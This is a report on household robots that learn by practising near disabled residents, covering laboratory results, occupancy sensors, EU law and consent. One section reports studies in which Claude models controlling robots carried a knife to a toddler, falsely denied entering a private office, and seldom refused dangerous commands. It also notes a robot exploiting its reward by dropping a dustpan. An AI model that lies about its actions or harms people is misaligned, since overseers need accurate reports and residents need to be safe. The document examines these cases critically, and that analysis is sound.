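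This design is attractive for a home because, if practice makes the robot worse, a caregiver could in principle restore the old behaviour by switching the correction off. But the limit applies to each step separately, so a run of small corrections in the same direction could still take the arm well off its usual path. The ten networks also predict only success at the task, so a correction that pressed harder on a resident's arm would still score well if it got more cubes into the bowl.

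Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged success in 20 attempts per task at each checkpoint. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers removed either the preference for weak tasks or the check on the correction.

### Thirty interventions in six hours

Fang and colleagues describe a six-hour run in which the arm completed 456 episodes and a person had to rearrange the objects 30 times before practice could continue. In 21 cases an object had landed in an awkward position, in seven the objects were hard to separate, and in two something was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, and the average was 12.

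In the laboratory a researcher can do this between other jobs. A resident can't, so the caregiver would have to come about every 12 minutes. The robot would have to stop each time to let them reach in. If the house is empty, practice ends at the first failure that needs a person, on average after about 15 episodes. A three-hour outing would yield little more practice than a half-hour one, and the robot would need about 30 outings to complete 456 episodes.

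The interventions might still be worthwhile for a caregiver who is at home anyway. At ten requests a day, raising the success rate from 55% to 71.9% would prevent about 1.7 failures a day, so the number of failures prevented would exceed the 30 interventions in under three weeks. This assumes that one such run delivers the whole improvement and that the resident's requests resemble the practice tasks.

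A remote operator could probably recover some of the awkwardly placed objects by steering the arm, but not those the arm can't reach. The operator would also be a stranger looking into the home through the robot's cameras. It would be cheaper to use a tray with a raised edge, which would keep objects within reach, and to set up several practice areas, so that one badly placed mug doesn't end the session.

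The choice of tasks is a bigger restriction. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on tasks that leave the scene ready for another task. A robot can practise opening and closing a drawer repeatedly, but it can't undo a spilled glass of juice. Many of the jobs a resident most needs done, such as serving drinks or changing a soiled sheet, use something up or make a mess.

### Earlier robots that practised alone

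*Fully autonomous real-world reinforcement learning with applications to mobile manipulation* (Orbik, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes ReLMM, a system first presented in 2021, in which a small wheeled robot learned to pick things up from the floor. The robot learned to grasp first and then to find its way around. The grasping network also estimated its uncertainty, which helped the robot skip areas with nothing to pick up.

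ReLMM needed between 25 and 51 hours of practice, depending on the room, and the largest room was only about 10 square metres. Somebody changed the battery roughly every five hours and freed any stuck objects at the same time. In the simplest room, the researchers also tried a version that needed less human help at the start. That version took 64 hours instead of 25, and the robot left 23% of the objects on the floor instead of 12%.

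Orbik and colleagues argue that a learning robot eventually outperforms a hand-written program, and ReLMM did outperform one in every room. They also consider the learning little burden because it happens while the robot does its job. That is reasonable for an office that is empty at night, but 51 hours of a robot moving around and grabbing at things is a considerable burden in a bedroom.

Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024), in *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, moved on to larger objects. Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, practised moving a chair, standing a long-handled dustpan upright and sweeping up a paper bag. To avoid resets, it moved the chair back and forth between two places. A second Spot picked up the bag and dropped it where the first could sweep it again.

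Each run took 8 to 15 hours, after which the robots succeeded in about 80% of attempts on average. They worked in a pen of about 6 by 5 metres with metal railings. The researchers had mapped the pen beforehand, and a program blocked movements that would take a robot too close to the railings. The robots also needed guidance towards useful activity. When the researchers let one move its body and arm freely, it made no progress, and the arm could get caught in the railings or hit the wall when fully extended.

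While practising with the dustpan, the robot unexpectedly learned to raise it and drop it so that it landed upright. The reward depended mainly on the height of the handle at the end, so dropping the dustpan worked as well as placing it. Another method, which learned only from recordings and stayed close to the movements in them, reached the same 60% success rate. The new technique therefore brought no measurable gain on this task, and it could break something fragile, such as a cup.

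### Practising the skill that matters most

In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024), Kumar, Silver and colleagues gave Spot a set of fixed skills, such as picking up, placing and sweeping. The robot could learn only the settings for these skills, such as where to place an object or how fast to sweep, and it tried only values within ranges the engineers had chosen. The feeding robot that chose among six ways to use a fork was limited in much the same way.

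The robot decided what to practise by estimating its competence c at each skill, meaning the probability that the skill works. If a plan uses several skills in a row, and their successes are independent, the whole plan works with probability

c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × …

The robot predicts how much practice would improve each skill, calculates how much that would help with the tasks people have been giving it, and practises the skill with the largest benefit. Suppose fetching a cup means opening a cupboard (60% reliable), grasping the cup (90%) and setting it down (95%). The whole plan works 51% of the time. If practice could raise the cupboard skill to 70%, the plan would work 60% of the time. Raising the grasp to 95% would only bring it to 54%, so the robot practises opening the cupboard.

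Always practising the weakest skill would sometimes waste time. In one test, the robot had to get a ball onto a slanted table. Practising placing it there directly could never work, because the ball rolled off. The robot had to learn to put a ring on the part of the table that wasn't slippery, then set the ball inside the ring. After 240 uses of its skills, average success had risen from 0 to 80%. In a mock playroom, where the robot had to put two toys in a bin, success rose from 53% to 93%. Each of the five trials per task took only one to three hours. The percentages are rough, because Kumar and colleagues tested each trial on just three attempts at a time.

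They also assume that the robot can never get permanently stuck. FIND's arm got stuck 30 times in six hours, even though its tasks had been chosen to avoid this. Kumar and colleagues add that their work presupposes that robots should practise where they are deployed, and that whether they should depends on the deployment.

In *RoboRSI* (October 2026), a wheeled robot with one arm practised clearing objects off a household floor. It needed no correction or restart during its clean-ups, but people still did much of the tidying, because the scene was reset to a standard layout before every run, about once every 14 minutes.

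| Project | Practice | Result | Resets and human help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLMM, largest room | 51 hours | Missed 22% of objects; a hand-written program missed 35% | Battery changes and freeing stuck objects about every five hours |
| Mendonca and colleagues | 8 to 15 hours per run | About 80% average success | Map made in advance; second robot for sweeping |
| Kumar and colleagues | 1 to 3 hours per trial | From 0 to 80%, and from 53 to 93% | No resets between attempts |
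| Fang and colleagues | 6 hours in the run described | From 55 to 71.9% over five runs | 30 interventions in that run |
| *RoboRSI* | 24 hours over 104 runs | From no objects put away to some complete clean-ups | Scene restored before every run |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the robot that started with the most knowledge had the shortest practice times. Kumar and colleagues had supplied its skills, its object detectors and sensible ranges for the settings. This is good news for residents, because two hours of practice is much easier to fit around their lives than fifty.

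### When the resident is away

Someone who is confined to bed may seldom leave the house. If the resident goes out twice a week for two hours each time, Kumar's robot could finish a trial in one or two outings. A run by one of Mendonca's robots would take two to four weeks, and ReLMM's 51 hours would take about three months, even if nothing got stuck.

When a robot can practise alone also depends on what it is mounted on. An arm on a wheelchair goes out with the resident, so it can practise without them only when they are in bed and the wheelchair is parked elsewhere. A robot on its own base stays at home and can practise while the resident is out.

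The robot's practice schedule has to follow the resident's whereabouts, not the caregiver's. When the caregiver goes shopping, nobody is asking the robot for anything, but the resident is still in bed. Kumar and colleagues let their robot practise in its "free time", meaning whenever it has no task from a person. In this home, that would include the hours when the resident is alone and has nobody to stop the arm or pick up what it drops.

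It is probably most practical for the robot to practise in another room with the door shut. The door keeps it away from the resident, so it doesn't need to detect people, as long as it can't open the door. The caregiver can hear a crash and come to look. But the resident must still be able to call the robot back when they want a drink, and the robot has to put down whatever it is holding before it comes.

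The robot has the most hours to practise at night, but a resident woken by a falling saucepan can't get up to find out what happened, and a caregiver who has to free the robot every 12 minutes won't sleep. In the experiments with FIND and Spot, nobody asked future users how they would feel about a robot working while they were nearby, asleep or out. The people with ALS who felt safe with their robotic arms were steering them, so we can learn little from their answers about whether people would feel safe with an arm that moves by itself at night. A household could first try running the robot at night on chores it already knows.

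### Detecting somebody who lies still

If the robot practises in the bedroom while the resident is supposed to be out, it needs a reliable way to check that the room is empty. Common motion sensors, like those that switch on office lights, respond to warm bodies that move, so they may miss a resident who is lying under a duvet and can't move. Radar that picks up breathing or a pressure mat under the mattress should be better at detecting a still person, but the mat would miss a resident who has slid to the floor.

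Even a fairly good sensor can leave a considerable risk. Suppose the robot practises once a day, the resident is unexpectedly at home for one session in ten, and the sensor misses a still person 5% of the time. One session in 200, or about two a year, would then begin with the resident in the room.

If the sensor misses the resident once, they can be exposed to a whole practice session. At FIND's pace, an hour contains 76 episodes. If one episode in 1,000 caused a harmful contact, the chance of at least one in that hour would be about 7%. The true rate could be much higher, because a robot that has registered the bed as empty has no reason to avoid it. Repeating the check every minute gives only limited protection, since a sensor that has missed a motionless person will probably keep missing them until they move.

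A second sensor of a different kind helps a great deal if the two fail independently. With two sensors that each miss the resident 5% of the time, a session would start with the resident present only once in 4,000 days, or about every 11 years. But the failures may well be related, as when someone unplugs both sensors to vacuum.

Requiring evidence that the resident has left is safer than relying on a failure to detect them. The robot's practice switch could need a key that normally hangs on the wheelchair, and a reader by the front door could confirm that the wheelchair has gone out. If any part of this system fails, the robot doesn't practise, and the household loses only an afternoon's learning. The key shouldn't be on the caregiver's key ring, because the caregiver also goes out without the resident. The system would not detect a visitor or a resident who went out in a different chair,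 so a safety shield and low speed limits should stay on as a second barrier.

### What the resident comes home to

Practice in an empty room can still harm the resident later. After a session with FIND, the drawer may be open and the mug on its side. This hardly matters in a laboratory, but in a home, a cable or cup on the floor can stop a wheelchair or trip a caregiver who is lifting the resident, and a puddle is more dangerous than either.

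Small changes matter too. If the robot moves a call button 20 centimetres while wiping the bedside table, a resident who can't reach that far may be unable to call anyone until the caregiver happens to look in. Moving a mouth-operated switch, a drinking tube or the remote control for the bed can also put it out of reach. Engineers could mark these things as off limits, but it is safest to remove them from the room before practice begins.

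Practice may also leave the robot with a flat battery. ReLMM's battery lasted about five hours, so a robot that has practised all afternoon could be on its charger when the resident comes home and wants a drink. A simple rule can prevent this by ending practice while enough charge remains for the evening.

A worse policy is harder to notice. Physical Intelligence's box-folding robots slowed down after their first round of practice. In *RoboRSI*, the robot completed whole clean-ups but put away only one object in a later run. In one of Kumar's playroom trials, the robot succeeded in all three attempts midway through practice but in only two of three at the end. With so few attempts, this may be chance, but a household would have the same difficulty telling bad luck from a decline in the robot's reliability.

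The robot therefore shouldn't use its new policy with the resident on the evening it was learned. It could go back to its last tested version when practice ends, and the manufacturer could test the new one before releasing it. The robot could also photograph the room before practice and use the picture afterwards to put things back. But FIND's arm needed help when objects landed where it couldn't handle them, so a caregiver would still have to check the room before bringing the resident in.

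### Letting a general model choose

In FIND, the general AI model selects from eight tasks that people wrote. Fang and colleagues want future versions to discover new tasks. That would make practice far more useful in a home, where nobody can list every job in advance, but the model would also have to decide whether the kettle, the medicine drawer or the resident's ventilator is suitable for practice.

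*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) reports a test of five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation and answered in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and were much less safe. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

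The study was designed to bring out failures, so its figures don't show how often a robot would do this in a real home. But they show that a model which gives sensible answers about safety in conversation may not act on them when it has to interpret a scene through a camera. A manufacturer could easily miss this by asking the model whether it would practise near a sleeping person and accepting its answer. A better test would put a realistic figure under the bedclothes in a simulation, or a mannequin in a real bed, and count how often the model starts practising anyway.

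Honesty is also a problem, because when a robot practises in an empty room, people rely on its account of what happened. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A caregiver who asks whether anything was spilled near the bed needs a true answer. It would be wise to store the video and force readings where the model can't alter them, and to have a separate program check them for collisions.

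A household also cannot count on the model to refuse a bad instruction. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI systems controlling real robot arms were told to do five dangerous things. They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The benchmark measured obedience and did not let the models choose their own tasks. But a person might well set a robot's practice task too, telling it to "practise making tea" without thinking about who is in the next room.

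For now, a general model seems useful for choosing among tasks that engineers have already approved, as in FIND. If the model picks badly, the robot wastes an attempt at a task such as stacking cubes. The list should exclude tasks involving heat, blades, medicine or anything connected to the resident's body. The key and the sensors should continue to determine whether the room is empty, and the model should have no way to override them.

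## Law and consent for machines that keep learning after sale

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a learning robot in the European Union will have to follow the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), whose safety rules were written partly with such machines in mind. It replaces a 2006 directive, and there is no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

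### Duties that come with learning

The regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define. The manufacturer of such a robot has four main duties:

- The risk assessment has to cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the robot's behaviour to evolve.
- The control system has to keep the robot within a defined task and movement space.
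- The robot has to record how its safety software makes decisions, and keep each record for a year.
- It has to be possible to correct the robot at all times, so that it stays safe.

A more general rule forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A learned policy is arguably such a rule. On that reading, a robot may practise only if no policy it could learn would endanger anyone, so the protection has to come from something that learning cannot alter. A fixed safety shield could meet this condition, but constrained reinforcement learning alone could not, because its budget permits harm in some episodes.

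If the state of the art cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close as possible. But a manufacturer could hardly rely on this if it could have sold a frozen policy or let the robot practise in an empty room.

The limit on tasks and movement is harder to apply in a home than in a factory. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and that they change their minds. A resident may well want help with something the manufacturer never listed. Mahler leaves the problem to future technical standards.

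A robot can also cause harm while staying within its permitted space. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that moves a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches only the lamp, but the pitcher falls off the table. An arm could pull out a ventilator tube in the same way.

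Tsai and colleagues argue that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including when it cannot finish its task. If a practice session ends while the robot is holding a hot drink, it should put the drink down safely before it stops. They also want each restriction to stay in force until the robot has good evidence that it is no longer needed. Both proposals would suit residents, but they are research goals, and no one has yet shown that a robot can meet them.

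### Rules that assume people can get out of the way

The regulation requires that the operator can check that nobody is in the danger zone before a machine starts, or that the control system prevents a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine has to give a warning, and people must have time to leave or to stop it from starting, but a resident in bed can't do either. A feeding robot also has to start with the resident within reach, so its manufacturer would have to make that area safe enough not to count as a danger zone, for instance by limiting speed and force.

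The European Union requires the emergency stop to be quickly accessible and the controls to suit the foreseeable characteristics of the people operating the machine. For an arm sold to people with tetraplegia, those characteristics include being unable to press an ordinary button. The rules also allow the stop to trigger a protective movement, so activating it could lift the arm off the resident's leg instead of freezing it there.

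Self-driving robots also need a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop them, restart them or move them to a safe state. Mahler notes that the regulation does not specify when a person has to supervise. A manufacturer could therefore provide the function and still leave the resident alone with an unsupervised robot at night.

### When an outsider has to assess the robot

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent assessor, called a notified body, must assess. One covers safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and another covers machines with such safety systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the safety system.

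Compulsory assessment therefore depends on whether the protection itself learns, not on whether the robot explores beside a person. An arm with a fixed shield could practise above a resident's face without any outside assessment. This has some logic, since a sound shield protects the resident whatever the policy does. But the manufacturer alone would judge whether the shield was sound for someone who has spasms.

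The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) explains in its recitals, or preamble, why it treats self-evolving safety systems more strictly. These systems depend on data, are opaque and autonomous, and connect to other systems, all of which can make harm more likely and more severe.

A manufacturer can choose among three procedures, which Gorenflos López (2025) describes in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, written for the German machine builders' association VDMA. The notified body can examine a sample product that the manufacturer's later products must match, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each robot individually. The first procedure seems a poor fit for a shield that learns on site, because two robot arms that leave the factory with identical shields could have different ones after a week in different homes.

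### Whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving

Most learned systems stop learning before they are sold, so it matters a great deal whether "self-evolving" includes them. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, because they acquired their behaviour by learning. On this reading, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would still count. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and would gain business from this reading, but that does not make it wrong.

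The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen neural network meets half of this description, because it can no longer learn but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. Gorenflos López similarly sees many gradations between the two extremes and suggests that the European Commission's official guide might settle the matter.

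According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated in November 2026, the Commission has so far published four chapters of its own guide to the regulation, but the editorial group has not fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding even when it is finished.

The narrower reading fits the words better, because "self-evolving" would be an odd description of a network that never changes, and Mahler also treats the term as meaning self-learning. But freezing a network does not make it less opaque, so the broader reading is a better fit for the reasons. *Safe machines* (2021), an article from the time when the Commission proposed the regulation, similarly explains that it is hard to show that a learned model is correct, partly because the training data are only a subset of the possible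 inputs.

For a resident, a system that keeps learning still differs from a frozen one, because tests done before sale remain valid only for the frozen system. A manufacturer who is unsure of the law could choose the outside assessment.

### Applying the rules to three designs

The table shows when each reading would make third-party assessment compulsory, assuming the manufacturer sells the arm and its shield as one product.

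| Design | Only systems that learn in use count | Frozen learned systems count too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning arm, fixed shield with conventional sensors | No | No |
| Learning arm, fixed shield that finds people with a trained camera network | No | Yes, for the network |
| Learning arm, shield that also learns | Yes, for the shield | Yes, for the shield |
| Frozen arm, fixed shield with conventional sensors | No | No |
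| Frozen arm that relies on its trained policy to be gentle | No | Yes, for the policy |

A learning arm inside a fixed shield is the easiest kind of learning robot to get approved, provided the shield supplies all of the protection. The arm must still meet the special duties for self-evolving machines, and the shield can enforce the limits on its movement space. If the manufacturer also relies on the arm learning to touch a cheek gently, the policy performs a safety function. Because the policy keeps learning, it then needs outside assessment on either reading of the law.

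If the shield also learns, the manufacturer has a bigger problem than the assessment, because the shield could allow violations early on, as Goodall and Belardinelli's did. Those would be hard to reconcile with the ban on hazardous changes during a learning phase. A shield that could only become stricter would be easier to defend, although it may also stop the arm in an unsafe position.

A robot arm that does not learn after sale avoids most of these difficulties until the manufacturer updates it. The risk assessment must cover updates the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. An unplanned change can count as a "substantial modification" if it makes the machine more dangerous and calls for certain new protective measures, and whoever makes the change must then have the machine reassessed. These rules work for a technician who installs new software, but they are less clear when the robot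 has modified itself, because no person made the change.

A company could also sell a shield separately for other manufacturers to fit to their robot arms. The shield might then fall under the regulation's other list, which includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, explains in draft minutes that companies can assess products on that list themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body for these products too.

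### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which would have applied to robots that use it, no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

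EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026), though the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Meanwhile, manufacturers will spend about 18 months under the Machinery Regulation without the AI-specific requirements. This gap is unfortunate because monitoring after sale matters most for a robot that changes after sale.

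Those requirements may never apply to many learning arms. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and only if the law also requires a third-party assessment. The Omnibus clarifies that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, which would probably include a policy that moves a fork towards a face. But if that policy works inside a fixed shield, the law does not require a third-party assessment, so the AI would not be high-risk.

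### When the arm is a medical device

The manufacturer's stated purpose largely decides whether a robot arm is a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products intended to compensate for an injury or disability. A company could therefore sell the same arm as a household helper under the machinery rules and as a medical device to people with tetraplegia. Where the medical rules cover a risk, they generally take precedence, but more specific machinery requirements still apply.

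If a robot is classed as a medical device, it needs a clinical evaluation and a system for monitoring it after sale, and its manufacturer must report serious incidents. These requirements would help detect a learned policy that gets worse, but only if somebody notices the harm. The robot may not need an outside assessment. Powered wheelchairs are in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers usually declare conformity themselves, and a robot arm mounted on one could be in that class too. The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, because the Omnibus changed this only for machinery.

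In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance, a power Congress made explicit in 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI allows for automatic updates and for changes that differ between patients.

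Such a plan would work well for a robot that practises, retrains and has to pass a fixed test before anyone uses the new policy, but badly for one whose policy changes after every episode, because there would be no time to test each version. A plan that listed "learns the resident's preferences" would also be too vague for an engineer to test, unlike one that listed "adjusts where the cup stops, by up to 2 centimetres".

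### Who pays when a learned movement hurts someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A company therefore can't easily argue that a robot was safe when it left the factory and learned the dangerous movement later. It also can't avoid liability by having the resident sign a waiver.

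The injured person normally has to prove the defect, which is difficult if the policy has changed since the accident. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The safety records that the Machinery Regulation requires could help, but the robot has to keep them for only a year, and an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim. The records also cover the safety software's decisions, so they might show that the shield approved a movement but not why the policy tried it.

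These rules give manufacturers a good reason to limit exploration. But compensation comes after the injury, and a resident who has no feeling in the injured leg may not be able to show when the injury happened.

### Whether practice is an experiment on the resident

Research ethics usually distinguishes research from care by purpose. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement that still underlies American research rules, describes research as activity designed to contribute to general knowledge. It adds that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or untested. By this test, when a robot arm learns how one resident likes to drink, its learning is closer to care, like that of a new caregiver. If the manufacturer collects data from the arm's attempts to improve robots in other homes, the same practice looks more like research.

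The resident faces the same danger in both cases, so the purpose is a poor guide to how much protection they need. A better test would be whether the robot exposes them to a risk they would not face if it used the best policy it already has. If it does, they should have the protections of a research participant, whatever the law calls the activity.

Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas and colleagues examined the related problem of AI systems that experiment on their own users in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016). They argued that such experiments pose risks of their own that had received too little attention, and questioned whether some common remedies would work.

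Exploration makes informed consent difficult. In an ordinary trial, researchers write down what they will do, an ethics committee reviews it, and the participant agrees to it. An exploring robot picks its experiments as it goes, so nobody can describe each one beforehand. But engineers can describe the limits on what it will try. A resident could watch the feeding robot's six ways of using a fork before agreeing to let it choose among them. It would be much harder to agree meaningfully to random variations in how a spoon enters the mouth.

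Residents also need risk figures they can relate to daily life. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day if it acted as intended 99% of the time. Someone who has heard only the percentage might agree to more risk than they realise. Residents should also know which injuries nobody has data on, such as those to people with brittle bones or no feeling in part of the body.

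### Saying no later

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, participants can withdraw at any time without being penalised. A resident may be unable to withdraw when it matters, for example if they are asleep, wearing a breathing mask or too tired to use an eye-controlled computer. If the robot treats silence as continuing consent, it will keep practising even when the resident cannot object.

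It would be better for consent to expire. The resident could approve each session of perhaps 20 minutes, and the robot would stop practising if it lost contact with their switch or computer. Approving each session would take some effort, but it would give the resident a chance to say if their neck is stiff that day.

Residents must also have a practical way to withdraw consent. If a manufacturer sells only robots that practise, or gives a discount to households that allow it, a resident who depends on the arm for drinks isn't very free to refuse. Manufacturers could offer the same robot with a frozen policy at the same price, and let residents switch to it without losing any service.

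People with ALS may agree to let a robot practice near them while they can still speak, then lose the ability to communicate quickly. Some also develop changes in thinking that affect their decisions. An earlier agreement can be good evidence of what someone wanted, but the robot cannot use it to detect that a particular movement hurts. The safest course is to end exploration near the body once the resident no longer has a reliable way to stop it, even if they once agreed to let it continue. When somebody else has to decide for the resident, research rules usually require either that the resident could benefit or that the risk is very small. Practice that mainly helps other households would rarely meet the first condition.

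### Caregivers and visitors

The resident's consent covers only the resident. The Machinery Regulation protects everyone in the danger zone, including a partner in the same bed, a nurse changing a dressing and a grandchild who has wandered in. Most of them can move away, but a caregiver supporting the resident's weight during a lift cannot let go to fend off the robot's arm.

Paid caregivers might lose their jobs if they refuse to work near the robot, so their employer should make sure that practice stops during care visits instead of asking each of them to agree. For visitors, the household could set the robot to stop practising whenever the doorbell rings. This loses little practice and avoids having to explain reinforcement learning to visitors, who may include young children.

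### The resident's own choice of risk

A simple ban on robot practice in occupied homes would take a decision away from disabled adults. In 1972, Robert Perske, an American writer on disability, called the freedom to take ordinary risks "the dignity of risk" and argued that overprotection can do harm. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities includes the freedom to make one's own choices among its principles. According to the recitals of the European Union's machinery law, technical standards should take the convention into account.

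European law lets adults buy portable chainsaws for their gardens, even though the Machinery Regulation lists them among products with a serious potential risk. If a healthy man may cut down a tree alone, it would be hard to justify forbidding his paralysed neighbour to let a slow robot arm try a new way of holding a cup. The neighbour may understand the risks well and still prefer them to asking a caregiver for every drink.

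Unlike a chainsaw, which normally stops when its user lets go of the trigger, a practising robot arm keeps moving when the resident does nothing. Manufacturers have to eliminate hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and only then inform users of the risks that remain. Residents can accept those remaining risks, but their consent does not excuse a manufacturer for a danger it could have avoided.

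This weakens the case for letting a robot learn to open drawers beside the bed, because it could learn that elsewhere at no risk to the resident. The argument from choice is much stronger for what the robot can learn only with the resident, such as the angle at which they find it easiest to drink. An informed resident who can stop the arm should be able to permit small, slow variations in such tasks, within limits that the learning cannot change. The same permission would give a resident who cannot stop the arm no control over what happens next.
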